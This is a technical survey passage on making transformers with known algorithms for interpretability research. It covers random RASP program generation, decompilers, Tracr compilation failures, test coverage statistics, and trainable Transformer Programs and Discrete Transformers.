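| 1 | `a = Map(add 1, indices)` | `tokens`, `indices`, `a` |
| 2 | `b = Select(indices, a, ==)` | `tokens`, `indices`, `a`, `b` |
| 3 | `c = Aggregate(b, tokens)` | `indices`, `a`, `c` |
| 4 | `d = SequenceMap(multiply, a, c)` | `indices`, `d` |
| 5 | `e = SequenceMap(subtract, indices, d)` | `e` |

Each position fetches the token after it, multiplies that token by the next position's index, and subtracts the product from its own index. On [3, 1, 2], the result is −1, −3 and an empty value for the last position, which has no token after it. The program is valid RASP but has no obvious use.

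Thurnherr and Riesen discard many of the programs the language model writes. They run each one on test inputs and reject it if it fails or if Tracr can't compile it. They also reject programs that average non-categorical values over several positions, because Tracr compiles these incorrectly, and programs with more than two SequenceMaps, because these can take minutes to compile instead of less than a second. After this filtering they had about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines, each with its compiled network, compared with 121 programs in *TracrBench*.

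In *Inverse Tracr*, Baker (2023) had already built a similar collection for a master's thesis at Cambridge. Baker's decompilers for RASP are meta-models, which are networks that take another network's weights as input. Lauro Langosco, one of the thesis supervisors, also works on meta-models. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco et al. trained one on about 4,000 image classifiers, some of which contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger with a chosen input. It identified the backdoored classifiers with more than 99% accuracy when the triggers were of the same kind as in training.

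Baker's generator never removes variables from the pool. It adds operations until the program has a set length, takes the variable at the end of the longest chain of operations as the output, and deletes everything the output doesn't depend on. The deletion shortens programs by about 30% on average, and the generator discards those that become too short.

Baker generates a program in about 10 milliseconds, but compile times vary more. A program with 30 instructions compiles in about 200 milliseconds on average, but some take 15 seconds, never finish or run out of memory. Baker therefore stops any compilation that takes longer than 60% of the previous ones did. With this rule, one machine can produce 800,000 programs and networks in less than a day. However, the rule favors programs that Tracr compiles quickly and drops many of the larger ones.

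### What decompilers learned from random programs

Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler uses the same kind of architecture as Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Its encoder takes the compiled network as input, with each weight matrix as one token, and its decoder generates the program using four tokens per line, one for the operation and three for its inputs.

They tested the decompiler on 1,000 new random programs in two ways. In the first, it predicts each token of the program given the correct preceding tokens. In the second, it continues from its own previous tokens, as it would in actual use.

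| Share of the 1,000 programs | Continuing from correct tokens | Continuing from its own tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles without errors | 60% | 91% |
| Gives the same outputs as the original | 41% | 73% |

The decompiler produces more working programs when its earlier lines are not corrected to match the original program. This is probably because independent lines in a RASP program can go in either order. If the decompiler swaps two such lines, its later lines can still refer to them correctly, provided it receives the lines it wrote and not those of the original.

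A program can also differ from the original and still give the same outputs. In one of Thurnherr and Riesen's examples, one program takes the absolute value of a count, and the other replaces negative numbers with zero. Counts are never negative, so both functions return the count unchanged.

Baker also reports a token accuracy of 73%, which is the share of individual tokens that the decompiler got right. If errors were independent, a decompiler with this accuracy would get a 20-token program entirely right about once in 540 attempts. Errors aren't independent in practice, but Baker says the decompiler struggled to reconstruct whole programs.

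Neither decompiler is close to practical use. Thurnherr and Riesen's is about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiles, and the weights of those networks are mostly zeros, unlike those of trained transformers. Baker tried to get closer to trained networks by using each compiled transformer as a teacher for a randomly initialised one, which learns to reproduce the output of every block. Its weights therefore come from gradient descent, but its algorithm is still known. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) instead rewrites the trained transformer itself as a RASP program, without using a second network.

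### More programs or more meaningful ones

Thurnherr and Scheurer object that random programs are often hard to decipher and don't correspond to realistic algorithms. Thurnherr had made the same point about the data he produced with Riesen. A person may need several minutes to work out what one of those programs does, even though it has only 5 to 12 lines. This hardly matters for training a decompiler, which requires many examples but doesn't benefit from the programs having names.

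Having a named task matters more for testing interpretability methods. If a method produces explanations in words, somebody has to compare them with a description of the true algorithm, and most random programs have no short description. A program written for a named task can also fail to do that task, so Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote a Python function for every task and compared each RASP program with it. A random program has no intended task, so researchers can check only that the compiled network does the same as the code.

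Circuit discovery looks like a better use for random programs, since scoring it requires only a list of the components in the circuit. But random programs often contain operations with no effect. Baker gives the example of testing whether a number is less than 6 when all the numbers lie between 1 and 5. The compiled network has a component for this test, but its result is always "true". A discovery method that leaves out this component describes the network's behaviour correctly but loses points when scored against the program. Baker reduced the problem by drawing constants from the same range as the inputs, but long programs still tended to produce outputs that barely varied.

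The collections also contain fewer different behaviours than their size suggests. Thurnherr and Riesen ran 10,000 of their programs on 1,000 inputs each. About 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program, although only about 5% were exact copies of another program. The share is probably higher in the full set of 533,000, because each program has more others to match. The repetition also makes the decompiler's results harder to judge. Thurnherr and Riesen generated the test programs separately but by the same method, so many probably compute functions that were already in the decompiler's training data.

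Ghanem and Finkbeiner (2026), in *The Shape of a Program*, avoid this by keeping only one program for each behaviour. They also leave out programs whose output is always the same. Their set has 8,316 programs, 5,816 for training and 2,500 for testing. Because no two programs behave the same way, every test program computes a function that is new to the model. They use the set to train models that reconstruct a program from its inputs and outputs, so they don't need to compile the programs.

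Each program is either a single operation or a combination of two. An operation might double every token, shift the sequence by up to three positions, compare each token with a constant, or count how often each token occurs. The grammar allows about 86,500 programs, but many of them do the same thing. For example, "equal to 5" gives the same result as the minimum of "at least 5" and "at most 5".

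Removing duplicates doesn't make the programs more realistic, and their size limit rules out most of the algorithms in *TracrBench*. For instance, no program in the set can sort, because sorting has to use counts to move the elements, and Ghanem and Finkbeiner's grammar allows a count only as the final result.

Another method makes small changes to algorithms that people already understand. *Gradient-Based Program Repair* (2025) describes RaspBugs, a collection made by applying 15 kinds of change, alone or in combination, to six programs by Weiss and colleagues. Some changes could occur in any language, such as replacing one arithmetic operator with another. Others are specific to RASP, such as reversing a selector or moving an index by one. Each variant is close to a recognisable algorithm, so a reader can describe it as, say, a sorting program with a particular fault, but all the variants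 derive from the same six programs.

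## Checking a generated program and finding where compilation fails

A RASP program written by a language model may fail to do the task, or it may do the task in RASP but become a faulty network when Tracr compiles it. Thurnherr and Scheurer look for both problems with five checks, in this order.

1. The code runs without errors. This catches invalid Python and misused RASP operations, such as a Map applied to a selector.
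2. The program's outputs are correct. For each task, they wrote a Python function by hand and used it to produce 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs. The inputs are lists of random length between 1 and 10. This check catches wrong algorithms and forgotten edge cases.
3. Tracr's validator accepts the program. The validator is a part of Tracr that looks for operations that the compiler is known to translate incorrectly.
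4. Compilation finishes. This catches errors that appear only while Tracr calculates the weights.
5. The compiled transformer's outputs are correct on the same 1,000 inputs. This catches programs that Tracr compiled without complaint but incorrectly.

An attempt that fails any check counts as a failure. The second and fifth checks use the same inputs, so comparing their results separates the model's mistakes from the compiler's. If the program gives the right outputs but the network doesn't, the error must have come from compilation.

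GPT-4-turbo left 44 of the 101 tasks unsolved, but Thurnherr and Scheurer don't report how many attempts failed at each check. We therefore can't tell how often the model wrote bad RASP and how often it wrote good RASP that Tracr couldn't handle. The difference matters for building a larger library, because a better language model would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. Thurnherr and Scheurer also inspected GPT-4's first set of programs by hand, but they don't say how many had passed the automatic checks and turned out to be wrong, which would have been the best evidence of how reliable the checks are.

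### Why a correct program can become a wrong network

Most compilation failures come from a difference in how Python and the compiled network handle values. When a researcher runs a RASP program directly, Python passes each function only the values that occur for the given input, and these can be any Python values. The compiled network stores values as directions in the residual stream, and it has directions only for the values that Tracr listed in advance.

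One cause is an empty selection. A position that selects nothing receives a default value, which is `None` unless the programmer changes it. Thurnherr and Scheurer told the models not to change it because the programs would then fail to compile. In RASP, anything calculated from `None` is also `None`. The GitHub user langosco reported in *Invalid compilation caused by categorical Aggregate with default=None* that programs with several categorical Aggregates sometimes compile into networks whose outputs differ from the program's. According to langosco, this is probably because the network turns `None` into 0. If so, 4 plus a missing value is `None` in RASP but 4 in the network. DeepMind archived Tracr's repository in April 2025, so a fix is unlikely to appear there.

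An empty selection is sometimes correct. Three of the task descriptions, including the one for adding the last two elements, require `[None]` when the input has only one element.

Another cause is an Aggregate that reads from several positions where the programmer meant one. For example, a program might find the position of the largest element by selecting every element equal to the maximum and aggregating `indices`. On [3, 1, 2] it correctly returns 0. On [3, 1, 3] it selects positions 0 and 2 and returns their average, 1, which is the position of the smallest element. The network makes a different error if positions are categorical. The head writes half of the code for 0 and half of the code for 2, which isn't the code for any position. If the program aggregated `tokens` instead, the tie would cause no error, because the average of two 3s is 3 and two halves of the code for 3 add up to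 the whole code.

The validator is meant to catch this kind of problem. Thurnherr and Riesen relied on it to reject averages of non-categorical values, whereas *Tracr* restricts averages of categorical values. The two accounts probably differ because the released code can average only 0s and 1s, so numerical averages often fail too. Thurnherr and Riesen also found that Aggregate can't process decimal fractions, so a program that takes square roots and rearranges the elements should rearrange them first.

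Thurnherr and Scheurer give division by zero as an example of an error that appears only during compilation. They don't explain how it arises, but one of their tasks, dividing each element by the length of the sequence, suggests an answer. No input has length 0, so the program runs without errors in Python. But the length comes from a SelectorWidth, and Tracr lists 0 among the possible values of every count, so the compiler has to evaluate the division for a length of 0 when it fills in the lookup table. The programmer can prevent the error by having the function return an arbitrary number when the length is 0, since no input will use that entry.

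The network also accepts fewer inputs than the program does. DeepMind's documentation gives the example of a program that reverses a list, compiled for the tokens 1, 2 and 3 and a maximum length of 5. The RASP program can reverse [4, 2], but the network can't because it has no direction to represent a 4. The five checks can't reveal this limit, because their test inputs must stay within it for a correct network to pass. A library therefore has to state the tokens and maximum length for each network, or users may mistake the limit for a bug.

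Finally, some correct programs take too long to compile because the lookup tables of nested SequenceMaps grow quickly. Others compile into large networks, and some of Thurnherr and Scheurer's have 2.7 million parameters.

Not every failure has a known cause. Thurnherr and Riesen found that Tracr sometimes stops with an error on valid RASP programs.

### Adding the next element

One of the 121 tasks is to add the next element to each element, and to add the last element to itself. For [3, 1, 4], the correct output is [4, 5, 8]. The obvious program fetches the next element and adds it.

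```
next_index = Map(indices + 1)
fetch      = Select(indices, next_index, ==)
following  = Aggregate(fetch, tokens)
result     = SequenceMap(tokens + following)
```

The last element is at position 2, so the program looks for an element at position 3 and selects nothing. It returns [4, 5, None] and fails the second check. Every input has a last element, so a single test exposes the mistake.

The program has to avoid the empty selection, which it can do by computing the length and capping the index at the last position. Adding a Map that replaces `None` with a number doesn't work, because RASP passes `None` on without applying the function.

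```
everything = Select(tokens, tokens, TRUE)
length     = SelectorWidth(everything)
next_index = SequenceMap(min(indices + 1, length - 1))
fetch      = Select(indices, next_index, ==)
following  = Aggregate(fetch, tokens)
result     = SequenceMap(tokens + following)
```

The first two lines find the length as in the previous section, and the last three are unchanged.

| Position | Token | Next index, first program | Result | Next index, repaired program | Result |
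|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | None | 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

The repair adds a Select and a SelectorWidth and turns the Map into a SequenceMap. If each use of `tokens` and `indices` counts as an operation, as in Thurnherr and Scheurer's measure of difficulty, the program grows from 8 operations to 12, and the four extra operations are there because of the last element.

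The network also grows from four layers to six. Finding the length takes an attention head and a feed-forward layer, and capping the index takes another feed-forward layer, with an empty attention layer in between. With a maximum length of 10, the table for the capped index has 10 × 11 = 110 entries, one for each pairing of the 10 indices and 11 lengths that Tracr lists. The entries for length 0 give an index of −1, which no input produces.

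### What 1,000 correct outputs prove

If a program fails on a share $p$ of inputs, it passes 1,000 independent random tests with probability

$$(1-p)^{1000}.$$

A program that fails on 0.3% of inputs would pass all the tests about 5% of the time, so a program that passes them all has a failure rate below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A program that fails on 0.1% of inputs would still pass them all 37% of the time.

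The evidence is somewhat weaker because each model had up to five tries at a task. If all five programs had different flaws, each affecting 0.3% of inputs, each program would have about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

The 0.3% figure also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Random lengths are good for finding mistakes with very short lists. If each length from 1 to 10 is equally likely, about 100 of the 1,000 inputs have a single element, and many of the edge cases are among these. Random elements are much worse at finding mistakes in tasks where the interesting inputs are rare.

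Testing for a palindrome is one of these. Suppose each element of a test input is drawn at random from ten possible tokens. A list of seven elements is a palindrome only if three pairs match, which happens with probability one in a thousand, and longer palindromes are rarer. About 400 of the 1,000 inputs have seven or more elements, but on average only 0.12 of these are palindromes. A program that returns "no" for every list of seven or more elements would pass all 1,000 tests about 89% of the time if it handled shorter lists correctly. Its failure rate on the test distribution is about 0.01%, so the statistical guarantee holds, but the program can't recognise any palindrome of seven or more elements.

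A simple remedy is to construct some of the inputs, for example by making half of them palindromes. For small networks, researchers can do better by testing every possible input. DeepMind's reversing network, with three tokens and a maximum length of 5, has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 possible inputs. With ten tokens and a maximum length of 10, there would be about 11 billion.

A proof can cover all inputs without running the program on them. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues develop automatic proofs for C-RASP, another simple language for what transformers can compute. They relate the problem to verifying programs in Lustre, which already has strong automatic checkers. Tracr compiles a different language, though, and a proof about a program wouldn't show that the compiler had translated it correctly.

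### When the outputs match but the algorithm is different

A program can pass every test and still use a different method from the one the task-writer intended. The repaired program above computes the length. Another program could use the first version's selector to find which positions have a next element. The SelectorWidth of that selector is [1, 1, 0], and adding it to the indices gives [1, 2, 2], the same positions as before. This program gives the same output for every input without computing the length.

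The methods can differ much more than this. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list first, and the other two look for repeated numbers. After sorting, one of the four only checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. This works because the possible tokens are exactly the numbers from 1 to 10. In a three-number version, the same method would wrongly accept [1, 2, 5] if 5 were a possible token. Tests of the compiled network can't distinguish this method from one that checks the numbers themselves, because the two disagree only on inputs outside the network's vocabulary.

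The answer key is still correct if compilation worked, because the network runs the program that Tracr received, whether or not anyone expected that program. But researchers have to score an interpretability method against the code rather than the task description, because different algorithms can do the same task. For example, the explanation that the network computes the length of the input is right for one of the two next-element programs and wrong for the other. Even a program that does the wrong task can be used as ground truth under a different name, as long as the network does the same thing as the program.

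Thurnherr and Scheurer's five checks compare only final outputs, and matching outputs are only indirect evidence that the network follows the program. An intermediate error could cancel out before the end, or could affect a variable that rarely changes the output. DeepMind gives users access to the compiled network's residual stream, layer outputs and attention scores, and each variable has its own labelled directions. A researcher could therefore run a stricter check by comparing every intermediate value with the one that RASP computes.

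### What people still have to write

This procedure would need a reference function for each task even if a language model wrote every RASP program correctly. The reference function is much easier to write than the RASP program. For the next-element task, one line of Python is enough.

```
[x + y for x, y in zip(s, s[1:] + s[-1:])]
```

A person who has never used RASP can write this. The harder part is deciding exactly what the task is. In Thurnherr and Scheurer's list, one task doubles the first half of a sequence and another swaps the two halves. For a sequence of five elements, the first half has three elements in one task and two in the other. Neither convention is more correct, so someone has to choose one and use it in both the description and the reference function.

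A language model could also write the reference functions. GPT-4-turbo's Python programs were correct for 96% of the tasks, although Thurnherr and Scheurer needed their own functions to measure this. At that rate, a library of 1,000 tasks would have about 40 wrong references. Most of these would make the checks reject correct RASP programs, which wastes attempts but doesn't put errors into the library. It is worse if the model makes the same mistake about a description in both Python and RASP, because the two programs then agree and the wrong RASP program passes.

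Having two different models write the references would reduce this risk, and a person could then read only the tasks where the models disagree. Both models might still misread an ambiguous description in the same way. The resulting network would run its program correctly but have the wrong task description, which would mislead researchers who compare a method's explanation with that description instead of the code.

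## Training a transformer that can be printed as code

A compiled library needs a reference function and a RASP program for every task. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) removes the need for the RASP program by training a transformer on inputs with their correct outputs and then converting the trained network into Python.

Friedman and colleagues restrict the transformer so that every permitted setting of its weights corresponds to a program, and training searches only among those settings. An ordinary transformer can't be printed as code in this way because its heads can read any mixture of directions in the residual stream.

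### Named variables, heads and lookup tables

As in Tracr's networks, each variable has its own directions in the residual stream. The network starts with two categorical variables, `tokens` and `positions`. Every categorical variable has the same number of values, $k$, which equals the maximum input length in the algorithmic tasks. Each head or feed-forward layer adds its result as a new variable and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. A network with two layers, one categorical head per layer and $k = 10$ ends with four variables, which take up 40 directions.

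A categorical head learns which variables to use as its key, query and value. It also learns a matching rule that assigns exactly one key value to each query value, for example "position 3 matches position 2". The head then copies the value from the closest matching position, or reads the start token if none match. This is hard attention, because the head selects a single position instead of spreading its weight over several. Tracr's programmers have to make sure that a head moving categorical values never reads from two places, whereas here the architecture guarantees it.

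Allowing only one key value per query value keeps the rules short but makes some comparisons awkward. In the RASP sorting program, a 3 has to select every 0, 1 and 2, which a single rule of this kind can't express. Friedman and colleagues also tried rules with several key values per query value, and found that accuracy was similar but the programs were harder to understand.

A numerical head uses the same kind of matching rule but adds up the values at all matching positions. The input includes a variable that equals 1 at every position, and summing it counts the matches, as SelectorWidth does in RASP. Heads in later layers can sum these counts. With at most 8 tokens, a count is at most 8 and a sum of counts is at most 64, so every numerical variable is a whole number in a known range.

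A feed-forward layer reads two variables and returns a new categorical one. It does this with a small neural network whose weights are unrestricted, but its inputs have only a limited number of combinations. Two categorical inputs with $k = 8$ possible values each have 64 combinations, so the conversion program can run the layer on all of them and write a complete lookup table.

The last part is a linear classifier. Each variable's value adds a learned score to every possible output, and the model predicts the output with the highest total. These scores remain decimal numbers in the finished program.

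### How training settles on one option

Gradient descent changes weights in small steps, but a head can't switch from reading `tokens` to reading `positions` in a small step. During training, the network therefore reads a weighted mixture of the options. Each option $i$ has a learned score $z_i$, and the Gumbel-softmax method turns the scores into weights

$$y_i = \frac{e^{(z_i + g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j + g_j)/\tau}},$$

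where $g_i$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution and $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose a head can read `tokens`, `positions` or the output of an earlier head, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. If the noise happens to be 0.3, 0.9 and −0.2, the sums are 2.3, 1.9 and −0.2.

| Temperature | Weight on `tokens` | Weight on `positions` | Weight on earlier head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
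| 1 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At high temperature, the head reads from all three variables, and the gradient shows which of them would reduce the error if it had more weight. At low temperature, the head reads almost entirely from one variable.

The noise is new at every training step, so a low temperature alone doesn't make the same option win every time. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, `tokens` would win about 67% of the draws, `positions` 24% and the earlier head 9%. Training also has to widen the gaps between the scores so that one option wins almost every draw. The matching rules work the same way, with one such choice for each query value.

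Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the training data, by the same factor at each step, so it was about 0.17 halfway through. They then removed the noise and kept the highest-scoring option for every choice. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke found in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) that accuracy can fall during this process, because later parts of the network may have adapted to mixtures of options that no longer exist.

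### What the extracted code looks like

Once every choice is discrete, the conversion to Python is mechanical. Each matching rule becomes a function made of `if` statements, and each feed-forward layer becomes a lookup table. The following rule comes from a network that learned to sort, shortened here by leaving out the first and last positions.

```
def matches(position, token):
    if position in {1, 2}:
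        return token == "1"
    if position in {3, 4, 5, 6}:
        return token == "4"

pattern = select_closest(tokens, positions, matches)
found   = aggregate(pattern, tokens)
```

The last two lines are RASP's Select and Aggregate, except that `select_closest` picks a single position. Position 0 holds the start token, so the smallest elements belong in positions 1 and 2. If the input contains a 1, the head copies it to these positions, and the classifier raises the score for outputting 1 there. The head and classifier do the same with a 4 at positions 3 to 6.

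This rule is a heuristic based on where numbers usually end up. On [0, 0, 1], the first two outputs should both be 0, but the head still finds the 1 and adds to its score, so other heads have to outweigh it. The RASP program from the first section instead counts the smaller elements.

The converter also shortens the code. It groups query values that have the same match, makes the most common result of a lookup table the default, and deletes branches the program can never reach. For one bracket task, these steps reduced the program from 9,975 lines to 892.

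### A learned induction head

Friedman and colleagues started with a task whose solution they could read in full. The input alternates between letters and numbers and ends with a letter, as in a1b2b2a. The network must output the number that followed the final letter earlier in the sequence, here 1, or an "unknown" token if the letter is new. There are four letters and four numbers, and sequences have up to 10 tokens, including the start token. The network had two layers with one categorical head each, no feed-forward layers, and causal attention.

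The model from the best of five training runs got every test example right. Its first head copies the previous token into each position, so in a1b2b2a the position of the 1 also holds an a. The second head matches the final a with a position that holds an a from the first head, and reads the 1 there. This is an induction head, the mechanism Olsson and colleagues described in language models.

The code also shows where the description "copies the previous token" is slightly wrong. At position 9, the first head reads from position 0 instead of position 8. This error doesn't harm the second head's search, because position 9 is the last position and no later position reads from it.

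### Results on algorithmic tasks

The main experiment used seven tasks from Weiss and colleagues. Earlier sections covered three of them: reversing, sorting, and counting how often each token occurs (the histogram task). In the double histogram, the output for each token is the number of distinct tokens with the same count. The most-frequent task lists the distinct tokens by how often they occur. In Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, which use one and two types of bracket respectively, the network labels each position by whether the brackets so far are balanced, could still become balanced, or are already wrong.

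Inputs had at most 16 tokens in the bracket tasks and 8 in the others. For each task, Friedman and colleagues generated 20,000 different inputs and used 16,000 for training. They tried eight network sizes with five random starting points each and reported the network that did best on separate validation data. The accuracies below are the share of tokens predicted correctly, so an output with one wrong token still counts as mostly correct.

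| Task | Token accuracy | Without numerical variables | Lines of code after shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.8% | 99.8% | 713 |
| Histogram | 100% | 83.2% | 160 |
| Double histogram | 98.4% | 55.9% | 423 |
| Sort | 99.8% | 100.0% | 635 |
| Most frequent | 75.7% | 64.1% | 666 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.3% | 99.4% | 892 |
| Dyck-2 | 99.1% | 99.2% | 733 |

The networks without numerical variables did much worse on the three tasks that depend on counting tokens. They did as well as before on the bracket tasks, which is surprising because the natural solution is to count the open brackets. On inputs of only 16 tokens, a network can apparently do well by recognising short patterns. One learned Dyck-2 program, for example, detects an opening bracket followed directly by a closing bracket of the wrong type, and passes this information to later positions.

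The networks are also larger than the tasks require. Weiss and colleagues' programs for reversing and sorting need two layers with one head each, while the best learned programs have three layers with eight heads each.

Ordinary transformers of two or three layers did better than the Transformer Programs on every task except the two histogram tasks, perhaps because the numerical heads in Transformer Programs have counting built in. Accuracy fell for both kinds of network when Friedman and colleagues doubled the maximum length from 8 to 16, and fell further when they also doubled the number of possible tokens. The Transformer Programs lost more accuracy, and in the hardest setting they were over 50 points behind.

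### Why longer inputs cause trouble

The restrictions on the architecture don't explain all of these failures. Reversal, for example, can be solved correctly with two layers of one head each. The first head finds the end-of-sequence token and copies its position to all other positions. A feed-forward layer subtracts each position from this number, and the second head reads the token at the resulting position.

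Friedman and colleagues set parts of this solution by hand and let training find the rest, using inputs of up to 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 16. They never set the function inside the feed-forward layer or the classifier by hand.

| Additional parts left to training | Token accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 100%, 100%, 81% |
| Variables that the feed-forward layer reads | 95%, 94%, 95% |
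| First head's matching rule | 99%, 84%, 78% |
| Variables that the first head reads | 36%, 44%, 42% |
| Second head's matching rule | 38%, 40%, 19% |
| Variables that the second head reads | 17%, 14%, 20% |
| All of the above | 23%, 24%, 24% |

So the network could represent the solution, but training rarely found it, mainly because of the attention heads. Friedman and colleagues write that one randomly initialised attention component is enough to make training fail. But in their results, runs that had to learn the first head's matching rule did nearly as well as runs where everything was set in advance. That rule is the simplest of the parts left to learn, because every position has to match the same token.

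One explanation is that the parts are useful only together. Until the second head reads the right position, computing the length of the input doesn't reduce the error, so the gradient does little to push the first head toward computing it. In the sorting program, by contrast, each guess improves the output a little by itself.

### Results on language tasks

Real text has too many different words for a matching rule with one entry per word, so Friedman and colleagues had the network learn to describe each word by a few categorical variables. Their best network for finding names in news reports used four variables per word, each with 32 possible values. One value of one variable covered words such as "at", "In" and "Saturday". A head copied this variable from the previous word, and the classifier used that value as evidence that the current word was a place and not an organisation.

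On this task, the Transformer Program had an F1 score of 76.1, which combines the share of names it found with the share of its answers that were right. An ordinary transformer trained on the same data scored 70.5, and giving each word its most common label in the training data scored 66.2. Both networks started from the same pretrained word vectors, but neither was a pretrained language model.

Friedman and colleagues also compared the two kinds of network on four text classification tasks.

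| Task | Word counts only | Ordinary transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 74.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| Positive or negative film review | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| Topic of news item | 89.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

The Transformer Programs performed about as well as ordinary transformers, but on three of the tasks a simple classifier that ignores word order did almost as well as either. So only the first task gives much evidence that the restricted network can learn useful interactions between words.

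### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to make training more reliable and the programs shorter, and changed three things.

The first change, to the relaxation, gradually replaces the softmax with sparsemax as the temperature falls. Sparsemax can give an option a weight of exactly zero. In the example above at temperature 1, softmax gives weights of 0.57, 0.38 and 0.05, while sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Unpromising options therefore drop out before the end of training.

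They also let a head mix its matching rule with graded scores that can rank several keys. A small network sets the proportions and is meant to favour the graded scores when the rule seems uncertain. They also add position information to the values that numerical heads sum, so that a head can tell apart equal numbers at different positions.

Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 91.8% on the double histogram and from 76.4% to 80.8% on the most-frequent task, and changed by less than half a percentage point on the other tasks. But Friedman and colleagues had originally reached 98.4% on the double histogram, so the large gain is relative to a weak re-run of their method. Lai-Dang and colleagues list 10,000 training examples per task instead of 16,000, which may explain part of the re-run's lower accuracy.

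On the most-frequent task, the new relaxation alone lowered accuracy to 73.6%, and only all three changes together reached 80.8%. This improvement may also be hard to reproduce, since Lee and colleagues averaged 65% with their own implementation of the method and 82% with the original one.

The programs did become shorter. Lai-Dang and colleagues measure length by counting active rules and operations. On the most-frequent task, the count fell from 1,334 to 894. On question classification, it fell from 5,520 to 827, while accuracy barely changed, from 84.2% to 83.6%.

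The added flexibility makes it less clear that the code fully describes the network. Friedman and colleagues can write out every lookup table because their numerical variables are whole numbers in a known range. They warned that this might no longer be possible with learned numerical inputs, and positional information that isn't a whole number raises the same problem. In addition, the example code that Lai-Dang and colleagues print for their attention heads contains only matching rules, with no graded scores or mixing proportions.

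### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Discrete Transformer, which is designed to produce formulas instead of long lists of cases. Every variable is a single number, which can be a decimal. An attention head learns to copy one number from one position. A small feed-forward unit reads two numbers and returns one. The output is a weighted sum of all the variables. Training again lowers a temperature, here from 10 to 0.1, until each part reads definite inputs.

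Zhang and colleagues don't translate the weights directly. They record what each part does on validation data and look for a simple description.

1. For each head, they test whether it always reads from a fixed distance back, or always reads the largest or smallest value among the last few.
2. For each feed-forward unit, they use symbolic regression, a search through formulas for one that fits the unit's inputs and outputs.
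3. They start from the output, ignore variables with very small weights, and replace each remaining variable with its description until only the input is left.

One task is to decide whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. A head fetches the previous bit, a feed-forward unit multiplies shifted versions of the two bits, and the output adds everything up. After simplification and rounding, the result is

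$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}.$$

For the bits 1 and 0 this gives 1, and for 1 and 1 it gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Zhang and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of about one millionth for this task.

Zhang and colleagues tested 24 tasks with whole-number outputs, and the extracted programs were fully accurate on 20. Accuracy was 98% or 99% on two others, 67% on dividing by three and 2% on a simulation of magnetic motion. An earlier method by Michaud and colleagues, which extracts programs from recurrent networks, solved 21 of the same tasks. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with decimal numbers, such as a moving average, which the earlier method can't represent. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, including palindromes, so these success rates apply only to tasks that suit the method.

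The Discrete Transformer gives researchers some control over which algorithm it learns. To find the larger of the last two numbers, it normally uses a feed-forward unit to compute

$$x_{t-1} + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - x_{t-1}).$$

When Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward units, a head learned to select the larger number and copy it. This gives a library two networks that do the same task by different known mechanisms, which is useful for testing any method meant to tell mechanisms apart.

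The architecture is poorly suited to tasks that combine information from many positions, because each attention head copies only one number and each unit combines only two. Zhang and colleagues note that such tasks may need more layers as the input gets longer.

### Learning a program or compiling one

For both routes, someone has to define the task and supply correct outputs. With Tracr, someone also has to find an algorithm that can be written in RASP, which GPT-4-turbo often failed to do in Thurnherr and Scheurer's test. Training replaces this work with a little computing time. Friedman and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes per network on one graphics card, although they trained 40 networks for each task.

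In return, the researcher gives up most of the choice over the algorithm. Someone who wants a network that sorts by counting smaller elements can write that program and compile it. A network trained to sort may instead learn dozens of rules for guessing where each number belongs, and the researcher can't tell which rules until the code is extracted. The counting program takes two lines of RASP, while the shortest learned program in the table above has 160, including some standard helper functions.

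Like a faulty RASP program, a learned program can be wrong and still be used as ground truth if the code does exactly what the network does. Friedman and colleagues' conversion is designed to guarantee this match for the discrete network. The Discrete Transformer's code is fitted to observed behaviour, so a researcher who uses it as ground truth has to accept a small remaining error.

Learned programs, unlike compiled ones, get their weights from gradient descent, so their algorithm is whatever reduced the training error, as in ordinary language models. But they are also restricted to separate variables and hard attention, and ordinary models are not. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) starts from ordinary models instead and uses Python programs to imitate the attention heads of GPT-2 and two newer models.

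The length of the code matters most when a method outputs an explanation in words. To judge an explanation such as "this network sorts by counting", someone has to understand several hundred lines of code along with a table of classifier scores. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that a program for a complex task is better thought of as a collection of separately readable features than as a single algorithm.

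## Checking whether a learned program is right

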